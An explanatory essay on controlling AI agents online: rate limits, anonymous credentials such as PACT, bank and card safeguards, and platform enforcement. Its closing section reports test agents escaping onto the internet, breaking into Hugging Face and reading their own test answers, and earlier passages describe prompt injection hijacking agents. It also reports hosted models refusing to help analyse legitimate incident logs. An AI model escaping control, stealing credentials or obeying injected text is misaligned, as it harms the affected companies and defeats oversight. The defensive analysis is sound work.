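Most real limits are much looser than 10 an hour. The table uses figures from four companies' 2025 documentation. Companies revise these limits, so the rough sizes matter more than the exact figures.

| Service | Published limit | Most that one account could do in 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, personal account | 500 emails a day | 500 emails |
| GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code | 5,000 API requests an hour, of which about 500 may create content such as comments | About 3,000 comments |
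| Bluesky, a social network | 5,000 points an hour and 35,000 a day, with 3 points for a new post | About 10,000 posts |
| Amazon EC2, which rents out servers | A bucket of 1,000 server launches, refilling at 2 a second | 44,200 launches |

Amazon's figure comes from the formula, since 1,000 + 2 × 21,600 seconds is 44,200. A separate quota on how much computing power an account can use at once stops a new customer long before it reaches that number. Amazon also limits the number of requests separately from the number of servers, because a single request can launch hundreds of servers.

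Gmail's cap is the only one of the four that is close to what a busy person might do by hand. For example, nobody writes 3,000 comments by hand in six hours. The other three limits seem designed to stop one customer from overloading the system, and an agent could do a lot of harm without exceeding them. A company worried about harmful agents could set a lower cap for new accounts and raise it for customers who show they need more.

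### Why accounts have to be scarce

John Douceur named the problem of one attacker with many identities in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He considered a network with no central authority, where members can check a newcomer only by making it prove that it has some resource, such as computing power. An attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest member can then pose as 1,000 members. The network must also test everyone at the same time, or the attacker can pass one test after another with the same machine.

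If a website gives each visitor a computing puzzle, the puzzle has to be easy enough for an old phone, so a fast server can solve it for a thousand false visitors. Douceur concluded that without an authority to vouch for identities, attacks using false identities are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modeled people who meet at random, choose whether to cooperate, and can come back under a new name after cheating. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have earned a reputation. This includes honest newcomers, because others can't tell them apart from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better.

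A service can set lower rate limits for new accounts. If each new account starts with a bucket of 2 tokens and gets 1 more an hour, fifty of them can take only 400 actions in six hours instead of 4,000. But a baker who has just opened her account would need 58 hours to email her 60 regulars. GitHub's documentation in 2025 listed a similar difference, with 60 requests an hour for visitors who hadn't logged in and 5,000 for those who had. Lower limits for new accounts don't stop everyone, because a patient fraudster can open accounts months ahead, and a thief can take over old ones.

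Friedman and Resnick considered an entry fee as an alternative. A fee lets a service trust newcomers, but it shuts out people who gain too little from joining to pay it. They also described a free pseudonym that each person could get only once, with encryption that kept the issuer from learning whose it was. Several companies are now trying to build something similar for the web.

### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable: pick two

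Cloudflare uses the term "rate limit trilemma" for the choice of two properties out of three: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. Today's web is decentralised and anonymous, so the number of accounts has no limit. Logging in through another company makes visitors accountable, but that company learns which sites they use. Cloudflare says that no widely deployed system makes the same party both anonymous and accountable. The closest precedent it gives is the certificate system that browsers use to check websites, in which common policies and public logs hold the sites' servers to account.

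Cloudflare's trilemma is an unproved rule of thumb, although Douceur's result supports what it implies about a decentralised, anonymous web. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, has the more modest goal of stopping abuse in bulk. A site can do that without knowing who a visitor is, as long as it knows that the visitor is under its limit and that the limit depends on something an attacker can't cheaply copy, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or a long-standing account. A VPN company, for instance, hides its customers' network addresses, so sites often block all of them together. If the company could vouch for each paying customer without naming them, a site could limit customers individually.

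### Privacy Pass

Cloudflare's researchers helped write the standard behind Privacy Pass, which grew out of work in 2018 to spare users of the anonymity network Tor from endless CAPTCHAs. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog on cryptography, describes it as the most widely deployed anonymous credential standard in the world. In one version it works like this:

1. The visitor passes a check, such as a CAPTCHA, with a company called the issuer.
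2. The visitor's browser picks a random number, scrambles it and sends the scrambled version to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs it and sends it back.
4. The browser removes the scrambling, which leaves a valid signature on a number that the issuer has never seen.
5. Later the browser gives the number and signature to a website, which checks the signature and records that somebody has used that number.

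The token shows that an issuer the website trusts once approved this visitor. It doesn't identify the visitor, even if the issuer and the website compare records.

That privacy creates the scheme's main weakness as a rate limit. Suppose an issuer gives an agent 100 tokens and the agent begins attacking a site with the second one. The site can't cancel the other 98 because it can't tell them apart from everybody else's. It could reject all of the issuer's tokens, but then honest visitors couldn't use theirs either. In the formula, each account gets 100 actions whatever the value of *T*, so 50 accounts get 5,000 even if the site notices the abuse immediately. The remaining protection is for the issuer to hand out fewer tokens at a time, which means checking everyone more often.

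Privacy Pass also gives sites no way to report on an issuer's quality, which Cloudflare says makes it hard for new issuers to earn trust. Mozilla notes that the established uses work partly because a few parties agreed in advance who would issue tokens and who would accept them. Apple's version, for example, relies on Apple vouching for its own devices. Mozilla argues that wide use of this version would tie web access to expensive hardware from a few manufacturers.

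### Credentials with a counter

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) replace a batch of single-use tokens with one credential that a visitor can use a fixed number of times. *Privacy Pass (privacypass) Internet Drafts*, a list of drafts before the IETF's Privacy Pass working group, credits the cryptography to Yun, Wood and Hernandez. Each use is unlinkable to the others, so a site can enforce a limit of 100 uses without tracking the visitor. The visitor makes fewer requests to the issuer, but a site that detects abuse after the third use has no good way to stop the other 97. The visitor can also prepare all 100 uses at once and submit them in parallel.

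Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) address both faults by replacing a visitor's credential each time it is used. Under the protocol in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026), a visitor with 100 credits spends one, which makes the old credential invalid. The site then sends back a "refund", which the visitor's software uses to build a new credential worth 99. If the site wants to stop the visitor, it refuses the refund and the visitor loses the remaining credits.

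With ACT, a shorter *T* reduces the damage again. An agent that attacks on its second request loses its other 98 credits. Copying the credential to 1,000 machines helps the agent little, because each spend must wait for the refund from the last one. If a request and its refund take half a second, one credential allows at most 7,200 requests an hour, however many copies of the agent share it.

The site still learns very little, since a spend reveals the number of credits used but not the balance, according to *ACT* (2026), a draft of the underlying cryptography. If a connection fails after the old credential no longer works but before the new one arrives, an honest visitor is left with neither. Schlesinger and Meunier let sites store refunds and resend them, but a site may delete them after a while, and the visitor then has to start again.

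ACT requires the same company to issue and accept the credits. A newspaper can use it to limit its own anonymous readers, but can't use ACT alone to accept a bank's assessment of someone the newspaper doesn't know. ACT also doesn't by itself stop a fraudster who obtains 50 credentials.

### Vouching across sites: MoLE and PACT

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) are meant to carry that opinion from one site to another. The idea began as requirements that Schlesinger (2025), who works at Google, brought to a web standards group in December 2025 on behalf of people at Chrome and Mozilla. After a workshop in May 2026, Cloudflare announced PACT on 22 June with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the shopping platform Shopify. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), published in July, is a draft of the underlying design.

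MoLE separates vouching for a visitor from enforcing the rate limit. An Anchor, a company that already has some reason to trust the visitor, gives the visitor's browser an Endorsement. A Moderator, often the site itself, decides which Anchors to accept and enforces the limit for the site.

Suppose the baker pays for a VPN, and the VPN company gives her browser one Endorsement a month. The miller accepts Endorsements from that company and four others. On her first visit, her browser exchanges the Endorsement for a Credential with a hidden counter. The miller learns that one of the five companies vouched for her, but not which. On later visits he learns only whether her counter meets his requirement, and he can raise or lower the counter or decline to renew the Credential. The Credential doesn't let him link her visits, though her network address, cookies or timing might.

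Schlesinger and colleagues' formula for the remaining exposure matches the token bucket's. If an abuser holds *E* Endorsements and can make *X* requests before a Moderator cuts off a Credential, the abuser can make *X* × *E* requests in total. *X* corresponds to *b* + *rT*, and *E* to the number of accounts. A fraudster with one Endorsement from each of five Anchors and 30 requests per Credential can make 150 requests. Adding Anchors lets in more honest visitors, but it also gives the fraudster more places to collect Endorsements.

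| Scheme | What the site learns | Who may issue it | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass | A trusted issuer approved this visitor | An issuer the site has chosen to trust | In use, with billions of tokens a day at Cloudflare |
| ARC | The visitor is within a fixed number of uses | Whoever holds the secret key needed to check it | Working-group drafts |
| ACT | How many credits the visitor is spending | The company that runs the site | Draft, with Cloudflare and Google exploring its use to limit AI agents |
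| MoLE and PACT | One of several companies vouched, and the visitor is within the limit | Any company can vouch, if the site's Moderator accepts it | Individual drafts, not released |

Prosopo's *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)* (2026) reports that an experimental version of Microsoft's Edge browser has begun letting sites exchange tokens so that someone who solves a CAPTCHA on one site doesn't face another elsewhere. This resembles PACT and is the nearest thing to a public test of it, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed that it is PACT. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* found no timetable for releasing PACT. Apple, whose Safari browser already uses Privacy Pass, isn't among the partners that announced PACT.

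### Weak Anchors and farmed tokens

Hiding which Anchor a visitor used protects the baker, but it means the miller can't give a bank's customers a larger starting allowance than users of a free mail service, because the difference would reveal the Anchor. Mozilla accepts that he would have to set everyone's starting allowance to suit the weakest Anchor on his list. He can then raise it for visitors who behave well, which is another way of making newcomers earn a larger allowance.

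The miller also needs to find out which Anchor is letting abusers through. Mozilla suggests a form of encrypted counting that would give him a score for each Anchor without exposing individual visitors. The section on this in the July draft of MoLE contains only a note about what to discuss. This is a serious gap because, according to the same draft, anyone who steals an Anchor's key could make unlimited Endorsements. Until the miller can measure Anchors, his safest choice is a short list of famous companies, which would make those companies the gatekeepers.

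rud.is (2026), a critic of the proposal, expects abusers to farm tokens. People with real accounts could collect Endorsements and sell them. If an Endorsement sells for $1 and buys 30 requests, each request costs the buyer about three cents. That would ruin a spammer who earns one cent a message, but a ticket tout who makes $40 a seat would hardly notice. The critic fears that the obvious fix, tying tokens to approved hardware, would bring back the idea behind Web Environment Integrity. Google abandoned that proposal in 2023, after it would have let sites check what browser, operating system and device a visitor was using.

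Both rud.is and Prosopo also raise concerns about legitimate visitors with no company to vouch for them, including Tor users and some people on Linux. Mozilla answers that these visitors could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, as they do now. They would then not be locked out, as long as sites keep offering those options. Prosopo sells bot detection, so it has an interest in arguing that sites will still need it, but it is right that a missing token can't distinguish a disguised scraper from a person with an unusual browser.

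### An agent with its owner's credential

PACT could help the baker's laptop agent where Web Bot Auth doesn't. Her agent has no well-known operator to sign its requests, but it could present her Credential. Schlesinger and colleagues say that a site couldn't tell from the Credential alone whether she or her agent was visiting. She would share one allowance with the agent and lose access if the agent misbehaved. Companies that run hosted agents could instead act as Anchors for those agents, and sites could decide whether to accept those Anchors.

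Cloudflare's announcement describes the tokens as proof that "a human is in the loop", but a phone number or a paid subscription shows only that somebody has something scarce. The agent may be working while its owner sleeps. Search Engine Journal's complaint that PACT doesn't address agents acting without a person is too broad, since the July draft allows separate Anchors for agents and even for autonomous crawlers. But the article is right that a token doesn't establish what an agent may do or on whose behalf. The miller would know that his visitor was under the limit, but he would still need the baker's approval before changing her delivery address.

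The penalties could also be harsh. Mozilla says that if many shops share one Moderator, behaviour at one shop affects access at all of them, for better or worse. If hidden text on a web page hijacked the baker's agent and made it flood a shop with requests, she could lose access to every shop that uses the same Moderator, even though none of them would know who she is. I can't see how she would appeal, because the Moderator couldn't find her Credential among the others to restore it.

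Anonymity also limits what a service can do about a deliberate offender. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft that applies MoLE to bots, acknowledges that anonymous authentication rules out controls that depend on knowing the abuser's identity. A site can cap each agent separately, but it can't blocklist a particular offender or give the police a name. That may not matter to a newspaper trying to keep scrapers from overloading its servers, but a bank that has just lost $10,000 to a single transfer needs to know whose account sent it.

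## How banks and card networks refuse an agent's payment

The bank knows whose account sent the $10,000 because the law requires it to check a customer's identity before opening an account. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that software can't simply become a customer in ordinary finance. An agent therefore needs an account that a person or company has opened. The identity check establishes who is responsible for that account, but not who is giving it instructions at the time of a payment.

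### A flour order paid by card

Suppose the baker's agent orders $180 of flour on the miller's site and fills in her card number. Four parties can refuse:

1. The miller's shop can reject the order before any payment starts. It is the only one of the four that knows what the agent is buying.
2. The payment processor, which runs the checkout, can block a card that looks suspicious across the many shops it serves. It can also call for 3-D Secure, a step in which the card's issuer checks the buyer, sometimes with a code or a prompt in the bank's app.
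3. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries the request from the shop's bank to the baker's bank. It can reject a card number that isn't valid for this kind of purchase.
4. The issuing bank, which gave the baker her card, receives the amount and the shop's name, category and country. It checks her limit, whether she has frozen the card, and how the payment compares with her earlier ones. It usually answers within a couple of seconds.

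A card approval only reserves the money. The merchant normally collects it when the goods ship, and can cancel at little cost until then. Later, the cardholder can dispute the charge, and the bank that issued the card can take the money back from the merchant's bank. This is called a chargeback, and card rules commonly allow about 120 days for it. The merchant usually bears the loss, unless the issuing bank approved the buyer through 3-D Secure, which generally moves liability for fraud to that bank.

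### The same $180 by bank transfer

If the agent logs in to the baker's online bank and sends the $180 directly, the shop's checkout, the processor and the card network are not involved. Her bank can refuse to send the payment, and the miller's bank can reject it. On the two US instant payment systems, FedNow and RTP, a completed transfer is final, and her bank can only ask for the money back.

The EU requires instant euro transfers to arrive within ten seconds, which limits the checks a bank can make and means it has to automate its decision. Since October 2025, the EU has also required banks to check that the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it doesn't. If an agent is making the payment, the agent sees the warning and may click past it.

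Holding a payment gives bank staff time to investigate it. Since October 2024, UK rules have let a bank delay a payment by up to 72 more hours when it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Staff then have to reach the customer. If an agent answers the customer's messages, the bank's question about a strange payment may go to the same agent that made it. Some agents can now handle phone calls too, and IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* relays an Axios report that agents had contacted bank call centres.

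### Which checks assume a person is present

According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), an agent that logs in with a customer's password has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own. The article adds that this access defeats multi-factor authentication "by design", but that is true only if the customer passes on the second factor or the agent can read it.

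| Check | What it relies on | If the agent has the baker's login |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check at opening | A real customer opened the account | Still shows who answers for the account |
| Password and texted code | Only she can supply both | Fails if she passes on the code or the agent reads her messages |
| Approval on her phone, showing payee and amount | She reads the screen | Works if the agent can't operate her phone |
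| Spending limit | Nothing about the payer | Works, as long as the agent can't raise it in her settings |
| Fraud score | The payment resembles her earlier ones | Payee and amount still help, but device and typing patterns may mislead |
| Hold until staff speak to her | She is the one who answers | Works if the bank reaches her directly |
| Claim for an unauthorised payment | She didn't allow it | Much weaker, because she gave the agent her login |

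European law comes closest to the third row. Its rules on strong customer authentication require two of something the customer knows, something she has, and something she is, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the approval must also be tied to the amount and the payee. If the baker approves $180 to the miller, an agent can't use that approval to send $1,800 to somebody else.

According to Biometric Update, Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity thinks 3-D Secure has become mainly a way of shifting liability, and that multi-factor login is useful but doesn't address the problem. His criticism applies to a code that proves only that someone was present at login, but is much weaker against an approval that names the payee and the amount, though the customer still has to read it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, has similarly warned that a reviewer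 of a bank's own AI systems who merely clicks "approve" isn't providing oversight.

### What Visa's, Mastercard's and Google's protocols bind

The card networks want agents to stop posing as their users. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, a developer registers its agent, and Visa lists the agent's public key in a directory. The agent then signs its requests with Web Bot Auth. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe the checks that Cloudflare runs for a shop. Cloudflare checks the nonce, a single-use value in each request, so a copied request fails even before its signature expires. It also reads a tag that marks the visit as browsing or paying. The shop can therefore refuse an unregistered agent, or one that tries to pay with a signature meant for browsing.

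VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that an approved agent transmits its intent, whether its user already has an account with the shop, and optionally payment details. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, the project's public description, says the signature lets a shop verify that an agent "has the user's permission to act". The signature doesn't prove that permission, because it is made with the agent's key, not the user's. The shop is relying on a registered developer's word that the user agreed.

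Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, puts the limits into the payment itself. It replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only under set conditions. According to Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*, a vendor's guide, the customer enrols the agent through her bank's app, the bank requests the token, and Mastercard's network checks the token's session, limit and permitted merchants before authorising a payment. Suppose the baker's token allows $200 an order, at flour suppliers only, until Friday:

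- The $180 flour order goes through.
- The network refuses a $260 flour order and a $180 purchase of gift cards.
- A $180 order from a fraudster who has registered as a flour supplier also goes through.

Hidden text on a web page could still send the agent to that fraudster, but the baker would lose at most $180 on the order, and she could cancel the token without replacing her card.

In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what a customer has allowed an agent to do. *Verifiable Intent*, an account by another vendor, ATXP, says that the customer sets the permitted merchant types, amounts and times before the agent starts. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* says that each party receives only the details it needs, for example to settle a dispute. The record addresses cases where a customer denies allowing a purchase and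 the merchant would otherwise have no way to show that she did.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, has the customer approve an agent's purchase with a digital signature. If she is present, the shop signs the contents and price of the basket, and she then signs it with a key on her own device. If the agent changes the delivery address afterwards, the signature no longer matches and the shop can refuse. If she will be away, she signs her conditions in advance, such as "rye flour, under $200, this week". The card network and issuing bank also receive a document showing that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present, so a bank could apply stricter limits to payments made in her absence.

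AP2's protection depends on where the user keeps her key. The agent can't use a key on her phone, but it might be able to sign anything with one on the laptop it uses.

These protocols don't stop an agent that ignores them. The baker's local agent isn't registered with Visa, but it can type her card number into the checkout form as she would, and the issuing bank then receives what looks like an ordinary online payment request. Several banks and card companies already offer virtual card numbers with spending limits, and she can get much of Agent Pay's benefit by giving the agent one with a $200 limit.

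### How much agents buy

Visa said in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of agent-initiated transactions, enough to show that the system works but far too few to show how well it handles fraud. Surveys from 2026 suggest that customers' caution is partly why growth has been slow. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that half of Americans have bought something with AI's help, but only 24% would let an agent shop and pay.

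Banks are also building systems for shops that sell to agents. Evident's *How to unchain your agent* describes JPMorgan Payments' work with Mirakl, a French commerce platform, to let agents buy securely for consumers. But JPMorgan has been much less welcoming to agents that log in to its customers' accounts.

### The banks' refusals in October 2026

On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that a spokeswoman confirmed the policy to CNBC the same day. JPMorgan doesn't allow third parties to obtain a customer's login and use it on her behalf.

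That largely supports Sada's statement that JPMorgan had locked agents out. But The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that agents can still read some data, such as balances, through Plaid or another company that connects apps to banks, though they can't send money or pay bills. The bank has given no timeline for allowing more.

Other firms took similar positions within days:

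- Citigroup bars outside agents from logging in or transacting, and allows limited read-only access through approved providers.
- Charles Schwab, a brokerage, blocks agents "in the tens and twenties" each week, by its chief executive's count. It is developing a connection through which agents could read balances and do research but not move money.
- Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. Its chief executive wants a person to approve money leaving an account.
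- Morgan Stanley has blocked outside agents from its platforms.

Schwab's figure covers only the agents it recognised, so the low number doesn't show that few customers use one.

There is also little evidence of harm so far. Axios reported that some agents had attempted actions their users hadn't asked for. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed a case of a customer losing money this way, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Banks can still reasonably refuse agents before a large loss occurs, but the limited evidence makes their other reasons for refusing worth examining.

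Banks' main financial reason to refuse agents is to protect their deposits. Meta's launch of Muse in September raised the prospect of agents that move idle cash to wherever it earns most. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) cites figures from a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half the three banks' combined earnings. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts customers' cash flow and moves their money to earn more.

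A ban on agents can also be the start of a negotiation over the price of access. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* describes how JPMorgan's 2025 dispute with Plaid over customer data ended with an agreement for paid access. JPMorgan had found that only 13% of data requests came from customers making transactions. Agent companies might also have to pay for access.

The security argument and the commercial one lead to different rules. A bank worried about stolen money would let an agent move the baker's savings between her own accounts, because a thief gains nothing from that, and would check payments to new payees closely. A bank worried about losing deposits would object most to transfers to her own savings account at a rival bank. The October announcements block all of these, so it's unclear from them which worry matters more.

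### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

Wells Fargo lets customers use AI agents at their own risk. Its notice *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that from 24 November the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from them, and that it may block some tools. National Law Review interprets the full terms more strictly, as treating every transaction an agent initiates as authorised and disclaiming any duty to monitor agents. JPMorgan has adopted similar terms for agents that get past its block. From January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does.

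Banks already have similar rules for human delegates. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) lets a customer appoint a delegate, such as a bookkeeper, who gets a separate username and password. The customer can restrict some users to viewing. She is responsible for the delegate's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", until she tells the bank to end the arrangement and the bank has had a reasonable chance to act.

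If an agent uses the baker's own password, she has the same liability but can't restrict the agent to viewing, and she can end its access only by changing her password. If the bank gave the agent a delegate's login, it could cap the agent's transfers, record them separately and end its access without interrupting hers. National Law Review recommends that banks consider offering approved connections with permissions and limits for each agent.

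US law leaves it partly unclear who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment the customer didn't want. Federal rules on electronic transfers limit what a consumer can lose to unauthorised payments, but they exclude payments by a person she gave her login to, until she tells the bank that the permission has ended. In *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, Nair, Basil and colleagues quote an industry source who takes the banks' side and says such transactions can't be called unauthorised. It's less clear how the exclusion applies if hidden text on a web page takes over the agent, or whether a program running on the customer's laptop counts as a "person" at all. The banks' new terms can't settle these questions alone, because federal law doesn't let a contract waive a consumer's rights under these rules.

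Card disputes have a similar gap. Chargebacks suit cases where a stranger uses a stolen card or a shop doesn't deliver. If the baker's agent orders 200 sacks instead of 20 and the miller delivers all 200, neither case applies. In September 2026 six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published principles for shopping by agents. The banks described the current allocation of liability as "unclear and inefficient" and said that disputes don't involve all the relevant parties. One missing party is the company that runs the agent, which has the record of what the customer asked for.

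### What regulators have said

Financial regulators have said little publicly about AI agents that customers use to deal with their banks. Bank executives raised the issue with the Federal Reserve, which declined to comment to the press. According to The Paypers, regulators privately welcomed the restrictions and think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise such agents and who is liable.

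On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for examiners who review a bank's own AI. It creates no new requirements, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), but it gives some idea of the regulator's thinking. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that the framework puts payment bots that act on their own in the highest of four risk levels, and that a simple bot able to start payments may be riskier than a powerful model that drafts memos.

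The rule that could matter most is stalled. Issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in October 2024, it required banks to share account data, free of charge and through dedicated connections, with companies that a customer authorises. A federal court blocked enforcement, and the first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. The bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August. Open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's representative, which could include an AI agent.

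### Stablecoin payments through x402

An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't need a bank's permission to pay. The x402 protocol, which Coinbase developed, uses a long-neglected web status code, 402 Payment Required. If the baker's agent asks a data company for wheat prices, the exchange goes like this:

1. The company's server replies with code 402, a price of one cent and an address to pay.
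2. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation that names the sender, recipient, amount and expiry time and includes a one-time number.
3. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation and submits it to a blockchain.
4. The server sends the prices.

When an agent pays from a wallet, the seller can refuse the agent, the facilitator can decline to submit the payment, and a company that runs the wallet can refuse to sign it. No bank compares the payment with the customer's past ones, and the customer has no right to a chargeback. The amount in the wallet is therefore the most reliable limit. A wallet holding $20 can lose at most $20, whether through one bad payment or 2,000 one-cent payments. Agents that use Cloudflare's new wallets also buy within parameters set by their creators, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (2026).

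x402 payments often use USDC, a stablecoin issued by the company Circle, and Circle can block an address from sending or receiving it. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to a victim. A freeze works only while the tokens are still at the blocked address, and a thief can exchange them within minutes for a cryptocurrency that has no issuer. The freeze itself can give warning. AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported in 2025 that Tether's freezes took two steps, both visible on the public ledger, and that people had moved about $78 million in the gap between them.

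| Payment | Who can refuse it beforehand | What can happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Shop, processor, card network, issuing bank | The cardholder can dispute it, often for about 120 days |
| Instant bank transfer | Sender's bank, recipient's bank | The sender's bank can ask for the money back |
| USDC through x402 | Seller, facilitator, wallet company, and Circle if it has already blocked an address | Circle can freeze tokens that the thief hasn't yet exchanged |

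### How often a freeze saves the money

The FBI publishes one of the few measures of how well freezes work. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly enough, its recovery team asks the receiving bank to freeze the money. In 2024 the team acted on 3,020 complaints involving $848.4 million, and banks froze $561.6 million of it, or 66%. A freeze usually makes it possible to return the money, but doesn't guarantee it.

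The cases the team takes on are not typical. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre that year, and the frozen money was 3.4% of that. Many of the other losses were unsuitable for a freeze, for example because the victim had paid in cryptocurrency or reported the loss months later. The figures also predate widespread use of personal agents, and these agents may make late reports more common. The baker would learn of her agent's 3 a.m. transfer only when she next looked at her account, whereas a person tricked into sending money remembers sending it.

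## Whether email, social and software platforms act in time

Timing matters even more to email providers and software platforms than to banks. A bank that hears about a fraud quickly can sometimes freeze the money, but an email provider can't take back a message that someone has read, and a software platform can't delete the copies of a program that people have already installed. Some of these companies check an action before it takes effect, while others remove the result once somebody notices a problem.

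### Mail providers check before delivery

Suppose the baker's agent emails the miller from the bakery's own domain. The miller's provider can run three tests to see whether the message really comes from there:

- SPF compares the sending server with a list of permitted servers that the domain's owner has published.
- DKIM tests a signature on the message with the domain's public key.
- DMARC requires at least one of those two results to match the address in the "From" line. The domain's owner also states what providers should do with a message that fails, such as rejecting it.

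Since February 2024, Google has required SPF, DKIM and DMARC authentication from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These bulk senders must also keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%, or 15 complaints per 5,000 messages, and Google advises staying under 0.1%. In November 2025, Google began rejecting more of the mail that breaks these rules.

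The rules work well against an agent that forges its address or sends advertising in bulk, but they do little to stop the fraudster who answers 40 enquiries about a flat he doesn't own. He sends far fewer than 5,000 messages, and his mail passes all three tests because it comes from a genuine account. His victims don't complain until they arrive at the flat. As with signed web requests, the baker's agent would also pass the tests if hidden text on a web page took it over, so the provider still needs its other filters.

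### Social platforms publish first

Social networks usually show a post as soon as an account submits it, so most of their enforcement comes afterwards. X's automation rules, as of 2025, let programs post through the company's official interface but forbid automatic replies triggered only by a keyword in someone's post. Under the same rules, X may permanently suspend an account whose owner uses a program to operate the website itself. Bluesky's guidance is that bots should reply only to people who have tagged them.

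If the baker's agent posts on X through her own browser, its first post breaks X's rules. X can act on that only if it recognises the agent, which is hard in that case. Otherwise X will probably act on what the account posts or on complaints about it. If the post is a lie about the miller, his customers may read it before X does anything. Posts can also arrive faster than moderators can review them. A moderator who checked a queue once an hour would probably have missed the start of January's flood of slogans on the agents' social network.

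### Code, packages and keys

GitHub's terms forbid accounts that a program registers by itself. They allow a "machine account" for automated work if a person sets it up, accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what it does. GitHub can suspend accounts that break the terms. Open-source projects also have their own defence, because a change that anyone proposes to the code (a "pull request") has no effect until a maintainer merges it.

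PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install packages of ready-made code, makes new packages available immediately, without anyone's approval. Outside security companies scan new uploads and report malicious ones. PyPI can then remove a package or quarantine it, which stops people installing it during an investigation. By its own figures, PyPI dealt with about two-thirds of the malware reports it received in 2025 within four hours, and more than nine in ten within a day.

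Cloud companies can revoke an API key within moments of deciding to, but they first need a reason. GitHub searches public code for strings that look like keys and alerts the companies that issued them. Amazon's cloud business then restricts what the user whose key was exposed can do and contacts the customer, but it doesn't delete the key because that could break the customer's own systems. GitHub's search wouldn't catch an agent misusing a key on the baker's laptop, because the misuse leaves no trace in public code. Her provider would have to notice unusual activity, such as a bakery that normally runs one server suddenly starting 40.

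### Hugging Face and the weekend attack

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people, was better prepared than most companies for an attack by agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally got out onto the internet and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and 14:14 on Monday 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. The agents spent the first part of that time on other companies' systems. They were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, according to the company's later timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

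Most of the actions failed, and the failures made the attack harder to see. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that its staff had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new routes. The company already used a language model to sort its security alerts, and it discovered the break-in by linking those signals. It then removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the credentials involved.

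By then the agents had obtained several credentials and read a limited set of internal data, including answers to the security tests that OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models that its users download. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. That suggests an alert may have waited over the weekend.

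Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Bot filters can turn away real customers in the same way. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines.

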